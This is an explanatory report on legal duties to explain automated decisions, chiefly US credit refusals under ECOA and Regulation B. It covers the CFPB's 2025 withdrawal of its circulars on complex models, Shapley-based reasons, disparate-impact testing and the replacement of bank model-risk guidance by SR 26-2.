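# When regulators dropped or weakened explanation requirements for automated systems, and what replaced them

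## What an explanation duty is and how one can be lost

An explanation duty is a legal duty to tell someone why an automated system produced a result, or how the system works. These duties are spread across separate areas of law. The United States has no general one, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, but federal credit law gives refused borrowers a right to reasons, and Colorado will require explanations of consequential automated decisions from 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions about them. Regulators have also written, or tried to write, explanation duties to benefit doctors who use software and officials who supervise financial markets. Some of these duties have since disappeared or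 shrunk, and at least one has grown.

### Four answers to one refused applicant

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan of $8,000 and the bank turns her down. Its software gave her application a score of 0.64, which estimates how likely she is to repay, and the bank refuses everyone below 0.70. The score came from a machine-learned model, a formula that a computer fits to past cases, here several hundred thousand old loans with a record of who paid them back. The bank's engineers chose the data and the fitting method, but the fitting procedure set the formula's weights, so nobody at the bank wrote the rule that turned her details into 0.64. A large model may have far too many weights for anyone to read.

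When she asks the bank to explain, it might give her the reasons for this decision: her debts are high for her income, and her credit history is short. US credit law requires roughly this. A lender that refuses credit must send an adverse-action notice with the principal reasons, meaning the few factors that mainly account for the refusal.

Or the bank might tell her how the model works in general, including what data it uses, what the score is for and what happens if it is low. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, separate this "system functionality" from the rationale of a specific decision. They also distinguish explanations by when they can be given. The bank can describe the system before she applies, but it normally cannot give reasons for a decision it has not made yet. If the formula is simple and fully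 published, however, she could work out the result herself in advance.

The bank might hand over the code. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) explains that this would help little, because a machine-learning system's code shows the fitting method, while the rule that led to her rejection was derived from the data. Even if she had the full rule, she could still wonder whether the bank had applied it to her. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) took a similar view in February 2025, in a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month. According to the CJEU's press summary of the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), "the mere communication of an algorithm" is not concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation.

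Finally, the bank might show her evidence that the model performs well, for instance that 97% of the people it passed last year repaid. The British privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), treats such evidence as an explanation, though that is open to question. Its guidance, *What goes into an explanation?*, lists "safety and performance" among six types. (The same guidance uses "outcome-based explanation" for an account of one person's result, which is close to the opposite of monitoring outcomes across a population.) Performance evidence cannot settle blame or innocence in a particular case, as Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) observe in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*. The model may have misread her file even if it is right about 97 borrowers in 100.

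How the bank gets its reasons depends on the model. If the model has six inputs and a fixed number of points for each, a clerk can read the reasons from the points. A complicated model needs a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards. One common form is feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the score, such as the amount lost to debt or to a short credit history. Another is the counterfactual explanation, which *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes. An algorithm searches for an altered application that is as similar as possible to the real one but gets the opposite answer. The bank can then tell the applicant, for example, that it would have approved the loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. The algorithm's designer has to define "similar", which includes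 deciding whether $5,000 of income is a smaller change than one more year at the same address, and the applicant never sees that decision.

Because the explaining method is separate from the model, it can be wrong about the model. Doshi-Velez and colleagues make this measurable. For an application *x*, the model predicts *ŷ*, and the explaining method supplies a simpler rule that predicts *ỹ*. The explanation is faithful if the two predictions match for *x* and still match when *x* changes slightly. A regulator could in principle require a minimum rate of agreement, or require agreement only in certain kinds of case.

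### Who receives it, and for what

The recipient of an explanation may be the applicant, or a professional who has to decide whether to follow the system, such as a doctor shown a treatment recommendation. Supervisors may want an explanation in order to inspect a firm, and the firm may need one itself, since a bank's risk staff ought to know whether a model's design makes sense before the bank uses it to lend money. An explanation that suits one of these readers can be useless to another. A supervisor with engineers on staff can use source code and a data dictionary, but the applicant needs two sentences she can check against her own records.

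The burden also falls on different people. Huang and Grote point out that when the issue is whether a model is reliable enough to use at all, its developers and the organisations that use it must show that it is, and the public is entitled to assurance that competent people have checked. When the issue is a single decision, the person affected has to find the mistake.

Explanations serve several purposes, which legal texts often fail to distinguish. A person may want to correct an error, contest a decision as unjustified, find out whether a lender discriminates, or establish who is responsible for a harm. Or she may just want a better result next time, an aim researchers call recourse. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that work on explainable AI has concentrated on recourse and largely neglected the review of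 wrong decisions.

Say the bank has attached a stranger's unpaid debt to our applicant's file. It can truthfully tell her that $5,000 more income would have got her the loan, but she will then look for overtime when she should be disputing the record. Huang and Grote conclude that counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to detect errors in data. They propose letting people submit a limited number of their own test cases to the model.

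Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that reasons without evidence give a person no way to contest a decision. Stewart coded 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among those with a result, challengers who got no evidence about the system won 1 case in 11, while those with at least partial access won 101 of 109. I would not rely on the size of this gap.

Stewart did all the coding alone and put doubtful cases in the "partial access" group whenever the challengers could make a specific, testable claim. People with strong cases usually can. Stewart thinks the difference is almost certainly due to selection.

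Individual reasons are least useful for detecting discrimination. A notice that cites debt and a short credit history reads the same whether or not the bank turns away one ethnic group twice as often as another. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest changing only the applicant's race to see whether the answer changes, but warn that a model can reconstruct race or age from other data, such as shopping patterns. Some discrimination appears only in aggregate. Stewart's example is a $365,000 settlement with the company iTutorGroup in 2023. The US employment regulator relied on patterns across many applicants to show that hiring software had filtered out older people, which no single applicant's explanation would have revealed.

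The law sometimes assigns responsibility without regard to the reasons for a decision. Under strict liability, the manufacturer of a badly designed product pays for the injury it causes, even if the design decision seemed sensible at the time.

### Dropped, hollowed out, never adopted

Dropping an explanation duty means removing the legal obligation, so that someone who could previously demand an explanation no longer can. Divorce law offers an example from outside computing. Until 1969, an American spouse who wanted a divorce had to show grounds such as adultery or desertion. California then removed this requirement, and every other state eventually did the same.

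A duty is hollowed out when it stays in force but requires less in practice, because of exemptions, a narrower reading or an end to enforcement. A duty that was never adopted was only a proposal and bound nobody.

Three borderline cases show how these categories differ. In May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator of consumer lending, withdrew a circular on credit decisions by complex algorithms, as the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records. The withdrawal dropped no duty, because the statute still required reasons, and it hollowed one out only if lenders can now get away with saying less. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, abandoned a plan for access to trading firms' source code in its *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020). Despite the word "withdrawal" in the title, that duty was never adopted. The CFPB's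 *Comment for 1002.9* allows a lender to give the reason "length of residence" in place of "too short a period of residence". A duty that can be met with such a bare phrase is hollowed out only if the law once demanded more; otherwise it is merely thin.

The statute book records when an explanation duty was dropped, but it may not show that one was weakened. To prove that, someone has to compare what people were told before and after.

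### The other safeguards

Several other safeguards get loosely described as "checking results". The same bank could use all of them:

| Safeguard | What the bank does |
|---|---|
| Outcome monitoring | After launch, it counts missed payments every month and compares refusal rates between groups |
| Pre-release testing | Before launch, it runs the model on 50,000 old applications that played no part in the fitting |
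| Preset limit | It blocks every automatic loan above $20,000, whatever the score |
| Process documentation | It records where the data came from, who approved the model and why they chose 0.70 |
| Incident reporting | It tells the regulator that a software fault wrongly refused 400 people |

The EU's AI Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, distinguishes between testing, monitoring and serious incidents. Testing data are used to confirm a system's expected performance before release, while post-market monitoring means collecting experience from its use. A "serious incident" is a failure that leads to a listed harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental-rights law. A model that gets slightly worse each month may never cause a reportable incident, but monitoring ought to detect the decline.

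According to Huang and Grote, a test predicts later performance when the test set is large enough and future cases come from the same distribution as past ones. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues that scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, do not indicate how AI models perform after deployment, but that is too strong as a general rule about testing. A loan model that engineers fitted during years of low unemployment may meet the second condition until the next recession. Monitoring lets the bank detect when the model no longer meets it.

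*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes rules that prescribe a technology or a level of performance from rules that tell firms to plan towards a public goal and let them choose how to reach it. Process documentation requirements are of the second kind. This approach makes sense where firms know their own systems best, but a bank can keep complete records on a bad model. Consistent answers do not show that a model is good either, since it can refuse the same good borrower every time; *Beyond accuracy* (2026) separates the stability of a system's answers from their correctness.

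Outcome monitoring requires an outcome that somebody can measure. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) cites reading medical scans as a field where regulators can compare software with people objectively, but notes that most human activities have no agreed measure of performance.

### When one safeguard replaces another

Doshi-Velez and colleagues accept that giving up explanations can be worthwhile. If a system makes fewer errors overall without them, society might prefer that version and monitor whether the errors fall on protected groups or repeatedly on the same person. But a regulator may also end a duty and call an unrelated existing rule its replacement. A safeguard replaces the old one only if it serves the same purpose and protects the same people, and if someone is required to act on what it shows.

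A replacement for an explanation duty can serve one of the duty's purposes and fail another. Suppose a legislature abolished adverse-action notices and required banks to monitor default rates instead. Our applicant would lose the notice that gave her some chance of spotting the stranger's debt on her file, and the default rate wouldn't help her find it. If the legislature had required banks to monitor refusal rates by ethnic group, the new rule would probably detect discrimination better than the notices did, but it still wouldn't help her find the error.

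The default rate also protects different people, namely the bank and those with money in it. Refused applicants never borrow, so they never default or repay, and the bank's figures don't show how many of them would have been good customers.

An explanation may not help if no one has to act on it. Stewart describes disputes that stall because a person has evidence but no forum to take it to, or because a successful challenge changes nothing, as when a credit bureau admits an error but leaves the record as it was. In six of the 168 disputes, all against online platforms, the challengers got full scrutiny of the algorithm but still lost, because a US statute, Section 230, shielded the platforms from liability. A monthly table of refusal rates has the same weakness if no official has to read it and no bank has to change its model when the rates look bad.

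This test also applies to the old duty. If a bank sent notices for years that no one could use to get a decision changed, applicants lost less than it seems when the notices stopped, and a fairly modest substitute could match what they had.

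## Reasons for refusing credit

Since March 1977, American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse someone credit. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to ban lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it extended the ban to race, colour, religion, national origin and age, among other grounds, and added the right to reasons, which took effect a year later. The right is still in the U.S. Code's *Equal Credit Opportunity* subchapter, and Congress has changed only which agency writes the detailed rules.

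The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) lists the purposes that senators and judges have given for the notice. Lenders who know they must explain a refusal should be less willing to discriminate. Applicants can learn how to improve their credit, or correct the mistake if the lender relied on wrong information. The senators also hoped for more competition between lenders.

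Requiring lenders to give reasons made most sense as a deterrent when a loan officer made the decision, since an officer who refused applicants because of their race had to write down some other reason. When a machine-learned model decides, nobody writes down a reason at the moment of refusal, but having to send notices may still affect which model a bank buys.

### Who must send a notice, and when

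The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which implements ECOA. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. The duty to give reasons covers refusals, closed accounts and worse terms on an existing account. It also covers an offer of substantially less than the applicant asked for, unless she accepts it. If the bank in the earlier example had offered $3,000 instead of $8,000 and the applicant had accepted, the bank would not have had to give reasons. A lender also doesn't have to give reasons to a borrower in default who asks for more credit on the same account.

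The notice normally has to be in writing and include the lender's name and address, a standard paragraph on discrimination and the name of the federal agency that oversees the lender. This first notice can lawfully omit the reasons if it tells the applicant that she can have them by asking within 60 days. The lender then has 30 days to answer her request.

Lenders that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year can do all of this orally. A business with revenue above $1 million gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing.

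### What counts as a specific reason

Regulation B requires a lender to give "specific" reasons for refusing credit, including the principal ones. Saying that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough, so the bank can't just tell our applicant that she scored 0.64 and needed 0.70.

Under the CFPB's official commentary, the reasons must also be factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, just because the applicant would find it odd. No fixed number of reasons is required, but the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help. If a computer scores the application and a loan officer then reviews it, the reasons must come from whichever stage the applicant failed. If the score is inconclusive and the officer refuses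 the application, the reasons must come from both stages.

The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* provides sample forms for telling applicants why they were refused credit. Form C-1 has a checklist of common reasons and a space for others, and a lender that uses it properly meets the requirement to give reasons.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires a separate disclosure that is easy to confuse with the principal reasons. When a lender refuses someone partly because of a credit score based on her credit file, it must tell her the score and the "key factors" that lowered it. The law limits the list to four factors, or five if one is the number of recent inquiries about her, and orders them by their effect on the score. These factors explain only the score. Two late payments may have lowered it, for example, while the bank refused her for a reason outside her credit file, such as a short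 time in her job. Under the commentary, listing key factors does not satisfy ECOA.

The FCRA also requires the lender to identify the company that supplied a credit report, as PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes. This may be the most useful line in the letter for an applicant with a stranger's debt on her file, because she can see whose records to dispute.

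### How little a lawful reason can contain

A lender has to name the factor but need not explain how or why it counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The lender also has some choice over which factors to name. The commentary describes two ways to pick reasons from a credit score. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the chosen average.

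These comparisons can disagree. Suppose a lender awards points for payment history, use of credit limits (how much of her available credit the applicant has already drawn) and age of accounts:

| | Payment history | Use of credit limits | Age of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Average near the pass mark | 30 | 17 | 14 |
| Her shortfall against that group | 10 | 2 | 4 |
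| Average of all applicants | 34 | 32 | 18 |
| Her shortfall against all applicants | 14 | 17 | 8 |

Use of credit limits ranks last among the reasons for refusal when the applicant is compared with people near the pass mark, but first when she is compared with all applicants. Payment history ranks first in the comparison with people near the pass mark. The ranking differs because people who barely pass also tend to have used most of their credit, so her 15 points for credit use are close to their 17.

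The difference could affect what she does next. She has 45 points in total. If the pass mark were 60, raising her points for use of credit limits to the average of all applicants would let her pass with 62, while doing the same for payment history would leave her at 59. She may also be able to pay down a card in a few months, whereas a record of late payments can count against her for years. Yet a lender that used the near-pass comparison and listed two reasons would name payment history and age of accounts, and leave out use of credit limits, her quickest way to qualify.

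With different numbers, the near-pass comparison would give the better advice. A counterfactual explanation is designed to find the change that would get her approved, but neither of these methods is.

The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to "either" of the two. This is a loose standard, because one method can rank a factor first while the other ranks it last. A principal reason therefore depends partly on a comparison group that the lender chooses and does not have to disclose.

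### Reasons from a machine-learned model

A machine-learned model has no such table of points, because the effect of one input often depends on the others. High debt might lower an applicant's score only slightly if she has repaid loans for twenty years, but a lot if she opened her first account last spring. The lender therefore has to use feature attribution to work out how much her debt contributed to the score.

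One widely used form is the Shapley value, which adapts a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players in a game. The lender picks a reference, such as a typical borrower near the pass mark, and switches the applicant's details to the reference values one at a time. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the model has only two inputs, debt and length of credit history:

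- With her own debt and her own history, the applicant scores 0.64.
- With the reference debt and her own history, she would score 0.68.
- With her own debt and the reference history, she would score 0.66.
- With both reference values, she would score 0.74.

If the lender switches debt first, debt accounts for 0.04 of the gap and history for the remaining 0.06. If it switches history first, history accounts for 0.02 and debt for 0.08. The order is arbitrary, so the Shapley value averages over both. Debt gets 0.06 and history gets 0.04, which add up to the full gap of 0.10. Debt has the larger share, so the lender lists it first on the notice.

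For a model *f* with *n* inputs, the value for input *i* is the average change in *f* when *i* switches, taken over all *n*! orders in which the inputs can switch. Twenty inputs have more than two quintillion orders, so software either samples some of them or uses shortcuts based on the model's structure.

For a plain points table, the order makes no difference, and the Shapley values equal the results of the commentary's subtraction. In the earlier example, with the near-pass group as the reference, they are exactly 10, 2 and 4. In this sense the newer method generalises the old one, and it also leaves the choice of comparison group open.

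It also has problems that the points table did not have. Inputs often move together, so switching them one at a time can create applicants who could not exist, such as someone with no card debt and three cards at their limit. The data used to fit the model included no such applicants, so the model's score for one may be close to arbitrary, but that score is still included in the average.

The lender then has to turn the attributions into a handful of phrases, though the model may have hundreds of inputs. Suppose three measures of card debt each lowered an applicant's score by 0.03, and four unrelated inputs each lowered it by 0.04. If the lender ranks inputs individually, it will list the four unrelated inputs and omit card debt, even though card debt lowered her score the most, by 0.09 in total. Adding up related inputs before ranking them would put card debt first.

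### Two circulars on complex models

Regulation B and its commentary apply to any credit decision, but their passages on scoring best suit systems that use a points table. The CFPB addressed complex models directly in two circulars, which are policy statements for the agencies that enforce consumer finance law.

In Circular 2022-03, issued in May 2022, the CFPB concluded that lenders must still give specific reasons for refusing credit when they use complex algorithms. They may not use such an algorithm if it prevents them from identifying those reasons accurately. The CFPB also concluded that lenders cannot use their failure to understand their own model as a defence.

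The Bureau commented on post-hoc explanations only in a footnote. It warned that such explanations approximate the model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for models that are hard to interpret. Lenders can do some of this validation fairly easily by altering the named factors in test applications to see whether the score moves as the attribution predicts, or by running a sampling method twice to see whether it gives the same four reasons. But testing the model can't show whether the near-pass group or the whole pool was the right comparison, so part of what "accurate" means here is a matter of convention.

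Credit union trade groups disagreed about how much the circular mattered. CU Times' *CFPB Issues Warning to Lenders Using AI for Credit Decisioning* (2022) quotes Elizabeth Sullivan of CUNA, who thought the circular contained no new interpretation of Regulation B and expected little impact. NAFCU feared that it would discourage credit unions from adopting useful technology. Both could be right, because even a reminder of an old rule can deter a lender that had hoped the rule would not apply.

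Circular 2023-03 followed in September 2023 and dealt with the sample forms. The CFPB (2024) told lenders that they could not rely on the checklist when the reasons listed did not match their actual reasons. Much of this was already in the commentary to the forms, which ruled out ticking the nearest box. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", even though the form offers "insufficient credit references".

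The newer part concerned data that applicants would not expect a lender to hold. If a model refused someone because of her profession, the Bureau thought that giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably be unlawful, even if the lender saw profession as a guide to future income. If a lender cut a credit line because of where the customer shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop, its location or the goods bought. The Bureau could point to a 2008 case in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the lender CompuCredit had limited customers' credit partly because of purchases at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

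The 2023 circular kept the rule that a lender could name a factor, such as "purchases at night clubs", without explaining why it mattered. In the Bureau's view, this made it more important to name the right factor, since customers would have to work out its connection to the decision themselves.

### The withdrawal of May 2025

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the Bureau gave the same grounds for all of them. It now wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced compliance costs. It was also cutting its enforcement back to what statutes require, partly because other agencies covered the same areas, so it saw no pressing need for guidance. Finally, it argued that nobody had a strong claim to rely on documents that were not binding.

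None of these grounds is an objection to the circulars' guidance on refused borrowers. The Bureau did complain that guidance had "in many instances" departed from the statutes, and it criticised a 2023 opinion on bank fees by name, but it made no such specific complaint about either circular on adverse-action notices. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, slightly overstates this in its library entry for the notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), which states that the notice contains no challenge to the content of any withdrawn document.

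The Bureau described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" while it reviewed the documents. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both circulars as withdrawn when it was updated almost a year later, on 2 April 2026. Liput's (2026) trade column, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the Bureau issued a new "Circular 2026-03" on complex algorithms in May 2026. This report is probably a mistake, because the column appears to be the only source for the new circular and describes contents very close to those of the 2022 circular.

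### Did the withdrawal change anything?

Diane Thompson of the NCLC said of the withdrawals, "The law is still the law." She is right about the legal text, since ECOA, Regulation B and the commentary on reasons all remained in force. The circulars had disclaimed any power to impose legal requirements on lenders.

The opposing view is that lenders lost the only federal instructions on adverse-action notices written specifically for complex models. How much they lost depends on which instruction one looks at:

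| What the CFPB told lenders | Where a lender can find it now |
|---|---|
| A complex model is no excuse for failing to give reasons | In the statute, which has no exception for technology |
| Ticking the nearest box on the form is not enough | In the commentary to the sample forms |
| "Purchasing history" is probably too vague | Nowhere in those words; it has to be inferred from "specific" |
| Lenders must be able to validate post-hoc explanations | Nowhere in those words; it has to be inferred from the duty to describe factors accurately |

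The first two rows support Thompson. But the withdrawal left a gap in guidance on the points in the last two, where lenders with machine-learned models need it most.

The gap may not matter much in court. In Bloomberg Law's *CFPB to Withdraw 67 Guidance Documents in Trump Pullback*, Christine Hines of the National Association of Consumer Advocates points out that judges can still read the old guidance and decide whether they agree with it. The Supreme Court had already ended judicial deference to regulators on unclear laws in *Loper Bright* (2024), so the circulars would have had to persuade judges on their merits anyway. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) warns lenders that state examiners and plaintiffs may have adopted positions from the withdrawn documents.

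The CFPB promised to give low priority to enforcement against companies that do not follow the withdrawn guidance. Because much of the two circulars restated binding law, this comes close to promising leniency to some lenders who break it. State attorneys general, the FTC, the Justice Department and the bank supervisors can still enforce ECOA, and refused applicants can sue under it. But the CFPB had dropped most of its own enforcement actions since February 2025, according to Morgan Lewis.

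There may not have been much enforcement on this point to lose. In *Regulatory Rollback* (2025), a podcast by Troutman Pepper Locke, a law firm that advises lenders, Chris Willis could not recall any CFPB action against anyone for giving reasons less specific than the 2023 circular required. He and his colleague Lori Sommerfield had seen little sign that lenders were changing their notices, and they thought most still used the general reasons on the sample forms.

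Willis overstated what the Bureau had asked for. He remembered it demanding the exact transaction, merchant and date, but the circular mentions details such as the type of shop and the kind of goods, and no dates. His account of what lenders did is still useful, because he sees many of them and had no obvious reason to say publicly that his clients' industry had ignored its regulator. But it is only an impression, and he gave no figures. It also doesn't show how many of those general reasons were wrong, since the checklist is accurate enough for a lender that scores only income, debts and payment record.

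There seems to be no public audit that reruns the models on a sample of refusals and counts how often the stated reasons were the ones that mattered most. No one appears to have compared refusal notices from before and after May 2025 either. The withdrawal may have greatly weakened the duty at the federal level, but if Willis is right, lenders were doing so little about the 2023 circular that applicants probably noticed no difference.

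The loss of the footnote on validation probably matters more. An applicant who reads "debts too high for income" cannot tell whether that reason came from a careful attribution. Finding out requires testing the model, which, short of a lawsuit, is left to the lender or an examiner. An examiner is more likely to ask for the test if a written instruction mentions it.

Since then, some other rules have become weaker and others stricter. The CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B in July 2026 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). According to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026), Colorado's new law will also require banks to show customers the data behind an AI refusal and let them correct it.

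By November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had a new framework for examiners who review banks' AI. The campaign group Better Markets objected that the framework ignored models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the group also wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. Most refused borrowers have had a formal right to an explanation for nearly fifty years. The audits would be new, and they could show whether the explanations are true.

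## Judging lending models by their results

An examiner can learn a lot about a lending model from who gets loans and who repays them, even without knowing why the model approves or rejects applicants. US regulators have compared approval rates between groups under disparate-impact law, and in their model-risk guidance they asked banks to compare a model's predictions with what borrowers later did. In 2026 the CFPB removed disparate impact from its lending rules, and the bank supervisors replaced their model-risk guidance with a looser version.

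### Disparate impact in three steps

Disparate impact is unjustified harm to a protected group from a neutral rule, whatever the intent. The Supreme Court recognised it in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, an employment case. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote Regulation B at the time, brought it into lending in 1977 under the name "effects test". NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) reprints the old official commentary, which comes down to three questions:

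1. Does a lender's practice have a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group?
2. If so, does the practice meet a legitimate business need?
3. If it does, could the lender meet that need as well by means that are less disparate in their impact?

The commentary referred lenders to employment cases for the burdens of proof. In those cases, the worker has to prove the disparity, the employer has to justify it, and the worker can still win by pointing to a better alternative. In the commentary's example, requiring a minimum income for an overdraft might exclude more women than men, but a lender could probably keep the requirement if income predicted who would repay.

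A lender could therefore break the law without intending harm, or stay within it despite a large gap in approval rates. To answer the business-need question, the lender does have to explain why it uses income at all. But it owes that explanation to a court or an examiner, and the explanation covers the rule as a whole, so applicants don't learn from it why the bank refused them.

### The ratio and the 0.8 benchmark

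Suppose 500 people from each of two groups apply to a bank. Its model approves 300 applicants from group A, or 60%, and 210 from group B, or 42%. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.70.

Analysts often compare this ratio with 0.8, a benchmark that comes from hiring. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, adopted in 1978, four federal agencies would generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The threshold was a rule of thumb, and Regulation B never contained it. The guidelines allowed that a smaller gap could still show adverse impact, and that a larger one might not if it was based on too few people.

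Nobody should treat a threshold for the ratio of two groups' approval rates as a legal line. If a lender approves 98% of group A and 90% of group B, the ratio is 0.92, which looks acceptable, yet the lender refuses people from group B five times as often. If five people from each group apply and the lender approves three from group A and two from group B, the ratio is 0.67, which looks alarming, but one more approval in group B would have raised it to 1.

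Comparing approval rates by race also requires knowing each applicant's race. Outside mortgages, US lenders generally may not ask for it, so analysts estimate it from surnames and neighbourhoods. An applicant with an estimated 0.8 probability of belonging to group B counts as 0.8 of a person in that group's figures. The group's approval rate is then Σ*pᵢaᵢ* / Σ*pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is applicant *i*'s probability of belonging to the group and *aᵢ* is 1 if the lender approved the applicant and 0 if not. The estimates can be wrong for people whose surname or address is unusual for their group, so even the basic ratio of approval rates between groups is partly an estimate.

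### Looking for a less discriminatory model

Suppose the bank's engineers find another model that predicts repayment equally well. It approves 58% of group A and 49% of group B, a ratio of 0.84. That is ten fewer people from group A and 35 more from group B than the original model approves. Under the old test, the bank would have struggled to justify keeping the original, because the new model meets the same business need with less disparity.

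The new model can still be challenged, even though 0.84 is above 0.8. With 500 applicants in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of nine percentage points or more only about once in 230 tries, so the bank would still need to justify the disparity.

Two models can be equally accurate but make mistakes about different people. One may rely heavily on how long an applicant has had credit, while the other relies more on her record of paying rent. If both predict repayment about equally well across past borrowers, the bank has no reason to prefer either on accuracy, but the two may treat recent immigrants very differently.

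The simplest way to search for such a model is to remove or replace one input at a time, refit the model and check its accuracy and approval rates. Engineers can also fit the model by minimising *E* + *λG*, where *E* is the prediction error, *G* is the gap between the groups' average scores and *λ* sets how much the gap counts. Setting *λ* = 0 gives the original model. The engineers then raise *λ* in small steps and stop when accuracy falls by more than the bank will accept.

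It is hard to decide how much accuracy a lender should have to give up by switching to the alternative. Under the commentary, the test was whether the alternative served the business need "as well", which a lender could read as ruling out even a small loss of accuracy. A plaintiff would reply that a difference too small to show up reliably in next year's data should not count.

### What bank supervisors ask about a model

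Model-risk guidance has a different aim, which is to stop banks from losing money through bad models. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued the main text, known as SR 11-7, in April 2011. On 17 April 2026 they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Both texts divide the checking of a model into the same three parts:

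| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness: do the design and assumptions make sense? | Banks should document the theory and logic, with support from published research and sound industry practice | Banks assess and document the design, but may find interpretability measures or comparison with other models more practical than evaluating theory |
| Outcomes analysis: do predictions match events? | Back-testing on a period that played no part in building the model, with early-warning measures for long forecasts | Back-testing is one of several options, depending on the model's purpose and the available data |
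| Monitoring: does the model still work? | Continuing checks, and a review of each model at least once a year | Frequency depends on the model, the data and how much the bank relies on it |

Conceptual soundness is the closest thing bank supervision has to a duty to explain, though the explanation goes to the bank's own risk staff and its examiners. The 2011 wording suited models that an economist could defend from theory. No theory explains why a machine-learned model with 800 inputs weights each one as it does, so a strict reading would have kept many such models out of banks. SR 26-2 lets a bank look instead at feature attributions, or at how the model's outputs compare with those of other models.

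This is a sensible concession, but two models fitted to the same old loans can share the same mistake, and their agreement will then look like confirmation. SR 11-7 treated comparing models as part of monitoring. SR 26-2 also lets banks use such comparisons in place of theory, so they can now partly substitute evidence about a model's outputs for an explanation of its design.

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. This is only a modest change, because rules the agencies adopted in 2021 already barred examiners from criticising a bank simply for failing to follow guidance. Supervisors can still act if poor handling of a model leads to a breach of law or an unsafe practice. SR 26-2 is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

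The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance, saying both are new and changing fast. The guidance still covers a conventional machine-learned credit score, but not a language model that summarises an applicant's bank statements for a loan officer. The bank has to decide for itself what controls such a system needs. In its bulletin on the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI. The bulletin also rescinded the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models.

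None of this helps a refused applicant much. SR 11-7 defined model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences" from wrong or misused models, and SR 26-2 narrows this to adverse *financial* consequences. A model that wrongly turns away good customers may cost the bank some profit, but the bank would have to notice the loss before it could act on it.

### Results that come late or never

Lending models produce their results slowly. A bank that launches a model for three-year loans in January 2027 will not know until January 2030 how many of the first month's borrowers repaid in full, and by then it will probably have replaced the model. It can count missed payments after three or six months, which is why SR 11-7 recommended early-warning measures. But early defaults can have different causes from later ones. Someone who misses their second payment may never have been able to afford the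 loan, while someone who stops paying in the third year may have lost their job.

A lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The bank in the example refused 490 of 1,000 people with its original model, and its records would look the same whether 100 or 300 of them would have repaid.

This also makes it harder to find a fairer model. If the original model underrates people in group B, the good borrowers it rejected are missing from the data on approved loans. Engineers who fit the next model to that data can't use it to correct the error, and they can compare the accuracy of two models only on people the original model approved.

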